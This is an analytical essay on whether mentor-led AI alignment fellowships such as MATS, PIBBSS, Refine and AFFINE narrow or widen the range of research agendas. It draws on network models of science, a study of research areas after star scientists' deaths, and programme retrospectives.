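The effect is less general than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, each round produced little data and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. Zollman had given the better drug a success rate of 50.1% and the old one 50%. A doctor would need about a million patients to tell those apart with reasonable confidence, but only about 100 to tell 60% from 50%.

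Alignment seems to meet some of these conditions. It has fewer researchers than most sciences, and evidence about which agenda will work on a superintelligence is extremely weak. But in the model, researchers who gather enough data will eventually find the truth, whereas alignment researchers may never learn whether control will work on a much more capable AI system by repeating experiments on a current one. Rosenstock and colleagues use such models mainly to suggest what to investigate in real communities. They think a result most deserves that follow-up when it holds under different settings, or when there is good reason to think the real community resembles the model.

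Zollman later found that stubbornness can also protect diversity. Scientists with extreme starting beliefs take longer to give up on an option, so the group keeps gathering evidence about it. However, Zollman warns in a 2010 passage, reproduced in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that limited communication and extreme beliefs together "make the diversity too stable". The group then does worse than it would with either alone.

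Mentor lineages could easily combine limited communication with stubbornness, since a fellow may hear mostly from one mentor and may have joined because of a strong prior belief in the agenda. The resulting disagreement might save a good idea from being abandoned, or it might keep researchers working on a bad one for decades.

On this account, groups need diversity that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then gives way to the evidence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways to improve group decisions, including sparse networks and people's reluctance to change, work by prolonging diversity. Zollman (2025) still describes the relationship between networks and belief as quite complex, with only a few general lessons. None of these models can determine how long alignment researchers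 should keep disagreeing, especially when AI companies may build much more powerful systems before the evidence is available.

### The argument that lineages narrow the field

People who worry about mentor lineages can put their case in four steps:

1. Few people can mentor, and newcomers can join only the agendas those people offer.
2. Mentors prefer newcomers who already think as they do.
3. Those newcomers stay on the mentor's agenda.
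4. Programmes recruit later mentors from among them.

Each generation of mentors would then resemble the last, and agendas that started without mentors would never get any.

Mentors are scarce, though a shortage of mentors doesn't always mean a shortage of agendas. MATS had almost as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024-25, so fellows were becoming more concentrated under particular mentors. The shortage is worst in small areas such as agent foundations, where losing one mentor can remove most of the places.

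The evidence that mentors prefer like-minded newcomers is mixed. Agent foundations mentors favour people who already know their theories, but many mentors of experimental work mainly want research skill, and most applicants who reach the final stage apply to several streams. Even mild favouritism could still matter over time. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models a profession whose established members decide whom to promote and somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs. In the model, this bias can let a false belief survive, so a science may never settle on the true theory.

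Their main example is university tenure, which a candidate usually has to win from senior members of the same field. In alignment, a newcomer rejected by one mentor can apply to another with different beliefs, or to another programme. Favouritism within each stream would therefore keep rival lineages separate without necessarily helping any one of them. Favouritism would be more dangerous among the advisers who choose MATS's mentors, because their decisions affect every track.

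Retention is the weakest step in the argument, because nobody has measured how many fellows stay on their mentor's agenda, and many of the fellows whose careers are known left it. Former fellows often become mentors, but they don't always teach what they learned.

Even if all four steps were true, they would not narrow the portfolio, because narrowing requires some agendas to gain more than others. Suppose two agendas have equal numbers of mentors, and their fellows are equally likely to stay and to become mentors. Each agenda then produces the same number of successors, so on average the split stays at half and half. The four steps therefore explain why a portfolio might stay the same.

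Even a small advantage in retaining fellows would be enough to narrow the portfolio. Suppose two agendas start with the same number of mentors, and one keeps 50% of its fellows while the other keeps 40%. The ratio of the first agenda's mentors to the second's then grows by a quarter with each generation. After five generations, the first has about 75% of the mentors, and the effective number of agendas has fallen from 2 to 1.6. Jobs at AI companies could create such an advantage for experimental work. Small agendas are also more vulnerable to chance.

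Programme staff can offset an advantage of this size, as MATS did when it moved away from interpretability. They have more trouble when several agendas share the favoured assumption, since a shift from interpretability to control makes the track counts more even without necessarily adding a different view of superintelligence. Mentors in different tracks often know each other, work for the same few employers and use each other's tools. Lineages may therefore spread shared assumptions more than they reduce the number of agendas, but no available dataset can test this.

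### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The best evidence that established scientists hold back newcomers comes from medical research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to small research areas after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

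They found each scientist's recent papers, then used a program that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords to find related work. This gave them 3,076 areas that had lost a star. They matched these to about 31,000 similar areas whose stars were still alive, to separate the effect of a death from a topic's normal rise and fall. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

After a star died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison areas, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total changed little at first, and within five years the newcomers had fully made up for the lost work. Papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations increased the most, by about 38%.

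Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the area before, not from the stars' existing rivals. These newcomers worked on the area's main questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited none of the area's earlier work rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of it did not rise. The new work mostly added approaches alongside the old ones and did not generally overturn what the stars had believed.

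Stars rarely seemed to block outsiders deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review government grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure, because the increase in entry by outsiders was concentrated in areas that had lost an especially accomplished star. Outsiders tended to enter less where the star's collaborators had more influence over funding or publishing, or worked together more closely, though these comparisons were often too imprecise to rule out chance.

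A dominant scientist may narrow an area without refusing anyone a place, and their collaborators may keep it narrow afterwards. For example, a promising newcomer to interpretability might avoid questions that a famous mentor's group already seems to own. A study of only the mentor's own fellows would miss that newcomer.

But the study does not establish whether the outsiders were wrong to stay away while the star was alive. After the death, they moved effort from other areas without publishing more in total, and the study could not fully value what those areas lost. Azoulay and colleagues also think the stars probably benefited society overall.

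Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to fields with very different ways of working. Life scientists have thousands of small, established areas to move between, and a typical star in the study had published more than 100 papers and received millions of dollars in grants. Alignment is much younger, and few of its mentors have had time for such careers. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping might even help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. The prospect of controlling a new area might also encourage someone to take the risk of starting it. The study could not test for these benefits, so they draw no policy conclusions.

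Leaders have left alignment agendas, but their departures are weaker evidence than an unexpected death would be. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they had lost hope, and they also withdrew the money. Outsiders who stayed away afterwards could have been responding to the leaders' exit, their pessimism or the loss of funding. Paul Christiano's departure from the Alignment Research Center might be a slightly better test, because its theoretical work continued. Someone could compare how many new people took up that work before and after 2024, though a single small organisation would not settle much.

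### The argument that lineages keep good bets alive

Defenders of mentor lineages think the field would be narrower without them, because newcomers might all choose whichever topic had produced the most exciting recent paper. A mentor can keep a group working on an unpopular question long enough to find out whether it leads anywhere, and can teach skills that would take years to learn alone.

Mentor lineages have kept some unpopular research going, such as Abram Demski's work on agent foundations and Vanessa Kosoy's small agenda. But this requires money and a place to work as well as loyal successors. A lineage can also continue after its original agenda has faded. Counting only Team Shard's mentors and fellows, for example, would overstate how well shard theory is doing.

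A research agenda's survival isn't always a benefit. An agenda may last because its researchers are patient or because they never hear a good argument against it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. One sign of patience would be that the mentor said in advance what result would make them stop.

The case for learning from a mentor is stronger. Critics of fast-growing training programmes worry that newcomers have naive views or defer too much. One reader of MATS's reply to these critics noted that the two worries are in tension, because people often have naive views when they learn from other beginners instead of from someone experienced. The reader argued that if the field has made any progress, newcomers should expect to defer to experienced researchers at first, and the field needs mentors who aren't embarrassed to teach.

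MATS wanted to avoid both a field of overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes and a field of people who copy their mentors' views without questioning them. In 2023 it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without automatically believing it. One month into the main phase, fellows had to explain in writing which danger their project addressed and how it would help. MATS also mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

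This is sensible advice but hard to follow. A fellow can learn a mentor's methods in a few months, but judging the mentor's assumptions may take longer than the fellowship. MATS reported what it encouraged, but not whether fellows' views became more independent. A simple test would be to ask fellows at the start and end of a programme how likely various agendas are to succeed. Fellows who moved towards their own mentor's estimates but couldn't give the best objections to them would have deferred to the mentor as well as learned the mentor's views.

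Mentors protect the field less reliably against fashion, because they follow it too, or respond to the same new results as everyone else. When Neel Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, it publicly urged other researchers to do the same. Nanda may well have been right, but a mentor with about 60 former fellows can change what many people work on at once. Sixty independent researchers would probably have reached the same conclusion at different times, and some would have kept trying.

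Mentor lineages best protect the field from research fashions when the mentors disagree about what the evidence means. One group can then change direction while another continues, and newcomers can compare the results. If every mentor responds to the same paper in the same way, having separate lineages offers little protection.

### Whether separate visions add up

The value of many lineages also depends on how well their work combines. Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people won't finish the job in a quarter of the time. People with a strong vision of their own tend to start a new direction, and he saw no real synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth and Kosoy. He thought a few like-minded colleagues and good support might make one of them about twice as fast. He had tried and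 failed to get several such people to lead research in one direction.

Soares considered this healthy, because the space of possible ideas is huge and few people have an intuition that can guide them through it. But it could also mean that recruiting more visionaries saves little time. If every vision takes exactly 30 years of work, the field would reach a solution no sooner with five than with one.

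Readers replied that visions probably differ in how long they take. If each still takes 30 years on average but has the same small chance of succeeding in any given year, the first of five independent visions would succeed after an average of six years. If each instead needs at least 20 years, and another ten on average after that, the first of five would succeed after an average of 22 years. Pursuing five visions rather than one therefore shortens the average wait for a first success by 24 years in the first case but only eight in the second.

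Others thought that research directions can benefit from one another even when they don't combine. A newcomer who can read about several failed approaches starts with a better understanding of the problem than the people who tried them had. One reader attributed some of the separation between directions to the field's culture. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas people on alignment forums can get more attention by reinventing an idea in their own terms.

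If Soares is right, adding fellows to an existing stream will speed up its mentor's work only up to a point, after which the field gains more from fellows who develop their own vision. Mentors can help fellows do this even when it takes them away from the mentor's agenda. Evan Hubinger did so by supporting Jesse Hoogland's new organisation, which took a researcher out of his lineage but gave the field a group working on a different approach.

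## Ways to widen the agendas newcomers meet

Jesse Hoogland started a new agenda with support from his former mentor, Evan Hubinger, but newcomers can't count on having a mentor like that. Besides accepting some mentors for variety, programmes have tried other ways to widen the choice of agendas. They can recruit different people, teach fellows about more agendas, give each fellow several mentors, or let fellows work without a mentor's agenda.

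### Recruiting from other sciences

Applicants who have all read the same forums will probably bring similar ideas to their mentors. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on job boards and on two online forums. Most of its fellows came from the AI safety community or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For that summer's cohort MATS also advertised on Twitter and through a YouTube channel about AI safety, but neither had yet brought in many applicants.

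PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, now called Principles of Intelligence) has recruited from a much wider range of fields. Its three-month fellowship pairs alignment mentors with researchers from sciences that study complex or intelligent behaviour. The first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. According to PIBBSS, about five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and the study of complex systems, and three from biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science.

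These fellows know things that their mentors don't, which probably gives them more say over a project than someone who arrives to run a mentor's experiments. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, had studied how army ants behave as a group. He set out to test whether a group of language models had abilities that a single, more powerful model lacked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in the same cohort, worked on how courts could make AI companies pay for the risks they create.

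The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress. They also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. But they were judging their own programme without a comparison group. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

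This kind of recruitment takes a lot of teaching. Fellows spent six weeks in a reading group before the 2022 programme began, and those who tried to apply their science to current AI systems often knew too little about machine learning. Fellows also wrote up too little of their work in time, partly because many had academic careers and preferred full papers to quick forum posts. Running the 2023 programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time organisers. In May 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended grants of $1,686,290 for the fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

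In 2023, PIBBSS asked fellows for three progress reports and ended the fellowship with a public symposium. Its organisers thought this led to more and better research. In 2024 the fellows were more senior on average and more of their work was ready to publish, but PIBBSS also found that more projects dealt with present-day AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, a method that many interpretability fellows at MATS already used. He contributed a useful result to this popular agenda by finding that the features sparse autoencoders pick out tend to occur together.

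Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 that year and worried about this trend. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), he wrote that moving towards mainstream interpretability would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann replied that some of the program's theoretical work had been intriguing but led nowhere, because researchers couldn't check their progress against the real world. Ammann wanted 10–15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning and would start to worry if the share rose above 20%.

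Adam Scholl and Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, disagreed about how new sciences begin. Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that they depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira thought Carnot and Shannon must have benefited from the industrial technology around them. Both could be right, since steam engines can inspire a theory of heat without being used to test each step of it. After the 2024 programme, PIBBSS planned to balance its research directions better, so its organisers evidently thought the mix had become too narrow.

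Others have borrowed the PIBBSS method. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. The programme accepted about one in 100 applicants, and its ten fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. They worked on cooperative AI and related questions, so the programme brought new people to an existing research area.

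### Teaching fellows about other agendas

MATS fellows can hear about other agendas at seminars and workshops held two or three times a week, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Past speakers have included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Lennart Heim of GovAI, which works on policy. Fellows have already joined a stream by then, so a seminar can't change the first agenda they work on, but it might affect the next one.

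In 2023 MATS described three kinds of training that it gave fellows:

- Breadth training taught them to review the literature, collect useful tools and notice gaps.
- Depth training taught them to form hypotheses they could test, learn the skills for their project and carry it out.
- Training in epistemology, or how to find out what is true, taught them to work backwards from a danger to research that would reduce it. In one exercise, fellows alternate between building a proposal and trying to break it.

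MATS had also begun to offer fellows regular individual meetings with staff who did not evaluate them, partly to resolve problems that fellows would not take to their mentors. Those problems could include doubts about the mentor's whole agenda.

In an open letter that year, Roman Leventov asked MATS to hold many more seminars on the philosophy of science and on research methods and strategy. He argued that doctoral students learn these subjects from their supervisors over several years, while MATS fellows have only months and depend heavily on how well one mentor understands the subjects. He found only two related seminars in the previous cohort's program: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

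One commenter replied that MATS existed partly to place people at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic, so Leventov shouldn't treat it as an incubator for independent researchers. Leventov accepted that people who join a team with a clear agenda have less need of the philosophy of science, but still thought that independent researchers and founders needed a lot of it. MATS pointed out that some alumni work independently or return to universities, and that it had already run several workshops on research strategy and planned more, including some on originality.

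Another commenter thought Leventov should have written to the mentors, because MATS probably deferred to them on how to do research. MATS confirmed that mentors had the final say on projects and supervision, while fellows could choose whether to attend the general curriculum. Voluntary seminars may mostly attract fellows who are already curious about other agendas, and those who most need to hear an objection to their mentor's agenda can skip them.

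Teaching fellows to judge agendas could help them choose among existing ones without producing many new ones. Leventov himself thought five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or perhaps fewer, would be enough given the field's limited time and resources. MATS didn't try to maximise originality either, although Kidd saw some chance that the field would need radically new approaches.

### Several mentors and rotation

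Some MATS fellows have more than one mentor. In summer 2026, MATS placed some with whole research groups, including Anthropic's alignment science team, the UK AI Security Institute and LawZero, an AI safety research non-profit. A fellow in a group can get a second opinion and depends less on one person's reference. But colleagues usually share an agenda, so they are more likely to disagree about the next experiment than about whether the agenda can work.

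Being mentored by both a control researcher and an agent foundations researcher would give a fellow a wider view, if the two mentors could agree on a project. The main drawback would be the demand on mentors' scarce time. Giving each of 120 fellows an hour a week with a second mentor would take 1,440 mentor hours over a twelve-week summer.

Programmes could also rotate fellows between mentors. Many American doctoral programmes in the life sciences have new students work in several laboratories before they choose a supervisor. Three ten-week rotations take up about 12% of a five-year doctorate, but even three two-week placements would take up half of a twelve-week fellowship. Each mentor would also have to introduce three times as many people to their work, most of whom would then leave.

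A fellow could learn in two weeks what daily work on an agenda is like and whether they enjoy it, though probably not whether its assumptions are true. Shorter trials would be more practical. In the MATS megastream, fellows already try projects for about a week, but nearly all the people who pitch those projects do experiments on current models. A programme could instead offer each fellow three days with a mentor from a different track. If staff assigned these placements at random, they could test whether the placements changed what fellows later worked on.

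AFFINE, a month-long seminar on aligning superintelligence, planned a different kind of rotation. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) describes a plan for participants to spend the first week moving between small groups of peers and then settle into groups of three to five. Linda Linsefors, who had organised other AI safety events, thought the fixed groups were a mistake. One of the organisers, plex, also preferred flexible groups, because people who keep mixing can teach each other more of what they have learned. Mixing requires almost no effort from mentors, but participants can only teach what they know.

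### Refine and research without a mentor's agenda

PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows in 2023 and let a handful pursue their own research without a mentor. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić wrote in *Retrospective* that they allowed this only if they were excited about the idea and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought it had worked well and could relieve the shortage of mentors. Since they chose these fellows for their independence, the result is weak evidence of how other newcomers would manage.

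Adam Shimi thought that existing programmes trained people for established agendas and that none specialised in helping newcomers create their own, so he started one called Refine. Conjecture, the London alignment company where he worked, hosted it in 2022. Refine paid participants about $3,000 a month after tax for three months and covered their travel and housing. They did not have to work on Conjecture's agendas or Shimi's own ideas.

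Shimi wanted more researchers who, like Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had their own radically different agendas. He acted as a generalist mentor who could find both value and faults in almost any approach. Conjecture hoped this would commit participants to fewer assumptions than supervision by someone with an agenda, and take less of established researchers' time. Five established researchers, including Kosoy, Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to evaluate some of the results at the end.

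The first cohort had five participants. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The plan was to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know whether they are right. Participants would spend the other ten weeks coming up with ideas, getting feedback and writing.

In November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 because, as he explained in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five participants had a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out a research idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

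By other measures Refine did well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five thought the programme was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but other researchers were more critical, and some participants had worked on the problem before they arrived.

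Shimi blamed three things for missing the original aim:

1. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist.
2. He had not selected hard enough for people who were ready to start at once, could cope with the strain of independent research, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.
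3. The programme spent too much time on feedback and on two of Shimi's own concepts. He would now begin with a tour of existing research and have participants look for as many holes as possible in accounts of the alignment problem.

The third explanation suggests that a mentor can pass on a way of thinking even without an agenda to teach. Shimi tried to minimise participants' commitments, yet much of what they discussed came from him.

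Refine was also too small to show that such programmes can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically different agenda, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five would succeed. Zero successes out of five is strong evidence only against success rates of about 45% or more, and nobody should have expected a rate that high after three months.

A commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought his test was a bit harsh, because even a very well-run programme would rarely produce a genuinely new direction and would most often succeed by producing a variation on an existing one. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short. Another participant in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether people seemed to be on their way to a promising new direction. That would be a fairer test after three months,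 but it would rely on established researchers to recognise ideas unlike their own. By now, anyone could look up what the five have worked on in the four years since.

Shimi also came to doubt Refine's aim. He thought that training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to answer the hardest question, which is what has to be done to solve alignment. This could be reasonable, in his view, if there was plenty of time or if the person running the programme had no plan of their own. Shimi did have a plan, so he returned to research, and Conjecture ran no second cohort. He expected MATS and PIBBSS to cover much of what Refine had offered, except perhaps reaching very different kinds of people. His doubt is therefore mainly about how he should spend his own time, and a funder with no theory of alignment might still want another Refine.

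### AFFINE and a month without output

AFFINE, a seminar created by 2024 PIBBSS fellow Mateusz Bagiński, took up some of the same problems in 2026. It brought 30 participants to a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May. Because so many people had applied, Bagiński and Roberts used *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* to invite others to join remotely. The seminar's 19 mentors included Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, Kosoy and Linsefors, who had been one of the five participants in Refine.

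AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* describes a seminar whose participants learned mostly by teaching each other. Each participant was meant to choose a topic, read and think about it, discuss it with others, and then teach it, usually to one person at a time. An app listed who was willing to explain what. Mentors gave talks and individual advice, but AFFINE did not assign each participant a mentor. Its organisers thought there were too few good mentors, and that working under a single mentor discouraged initiative.

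AFFINE's organisers also asked for no research output. They argued that programmes that expect results within a few months push newcomers to accept somebody else's framework, because nobody can build a new one that quickly. Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on results, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled in a comment on AFFINE's retrospective that the organisers called a compulsory session halfway through and told everyone to stop concentrating on work that others could easily recognise. In the end the organisers explained that they wanted ambitious theory, not experiments or anything that participants could make much progress on in a month.

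AFFINE therefore widened participants' choices only among theoretical agendas. They could hear about several of these from the people who lead them, which few newcomers can do anywhere else. But the organisers had already decided that the field lacked theory, so a participant who came away preferring control would have gone against the spirit of the seminar. AFFINE may broaden the field by bringing more people to neglected agendas, even if it doesn't give those people a balanced view of the field.

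Participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They gave it 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

These ratings show that people enjoyed the month and thought they had learned a lot, but not that anyone's understanding became more accurate, that participants considered more agendas than before, or that any of them will start a new one. AFFINE published no response rate and had no comparison group, and one month is too soon to judge long-term effects. Participants in an earlier MATS cohort also rated their mentor-led programme highly, at 9.4 on average, so high ratings aren't unique to this format. The organisers most wanted participants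 to think freely without worrying about output, and they admit that they can't measure whether this happened.

AFFINE could still learn something from participants' later careers. In a year's time, it could ask both the in-person and online groups which agendas they had seriously considered and which they had joined. The online group would be a useful but imperfect comparison, because its members were interested in the same seminar but missed the month of living and talking together.

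Before the seminar began, Johannes Mayer, who later became one of its mentors, worried that the organisers had no clear idea of how to teach people to do alignment research. Mayer argued that newcomers often read papers or study mathematics to avoid the harder work of thinking about a problem with no obvious next step. Bagiński answered that people first need to know which approaches have failed and why. He also planned to teach research skills, mostly in a follow-on fellowship, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

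Ngo objected to choosing people for being good team players, because this might exclude some of the most interesting scientists. Ngo also thought that telling people alignment is extremely hard doesn't help them find promising ideas, and wanted them to leave with a sense of why it is interesting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years at MIRI and had worked with Bagiński, strongly supported the seminar but warned that it could lose much of its value without a longer programme to follow it.

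The month had a budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants. The organisers hoped to support about ten of them for another eleven months, which would have brought the total to as much as $1.6 million. By the time they sought further funding, AFFINE had scheduled a second seminar for January and was discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS's organisers, but the longer fellowship was still a plan.

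### What breadth costs a short project

Seminars take little time from a fellow's research. Three one-hour sessions a week would take 36 of the 480 working hours in a twelve-week programme, or 7.5%. Studying other agendas full-time for two weeks would take 17%, or 20% if the programme lasted ten weeks. Refine's plan set aside two weeks for general study, and Shimi later thought participants had needed a more thorough introduction.

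Those weeks are especially valuable to a MATS fellow because they come before the extension decision. For the three-quarters of fellows who continue, two weeks would be only about 5% of the twelve-week programme and six-month extension combined. It would make more sense for fellows to study other agendas at the start of the extension, when they already have a place and are about to work more independently.

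Creating a new agenda takes much longer. Kidd thinks connectors, researchers who link theory to experiments, need 12 to 24 months of training. He considers MATS far from ideal for them because it chooses fellows to fit mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas. A two-year post is closer to what they need, and PIBBSS has advertised one in mathematics for AI safety with the Fields Institute in Toronto.

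An engineer who wants to build monitors at an AI company could reasonably spend all twelve weeks building one, while someone who hopes to lead a research group has more reason to study rival agendas first. But both have to choose a stream, and they could choose better if they heard the arguments against each one. Before applicants rank their streams, MATS could hold a few online evenings at which each mentor answers questions from a critic who works on another agenda. This would take each mentor an hour or two and wouldn't shorten the project.
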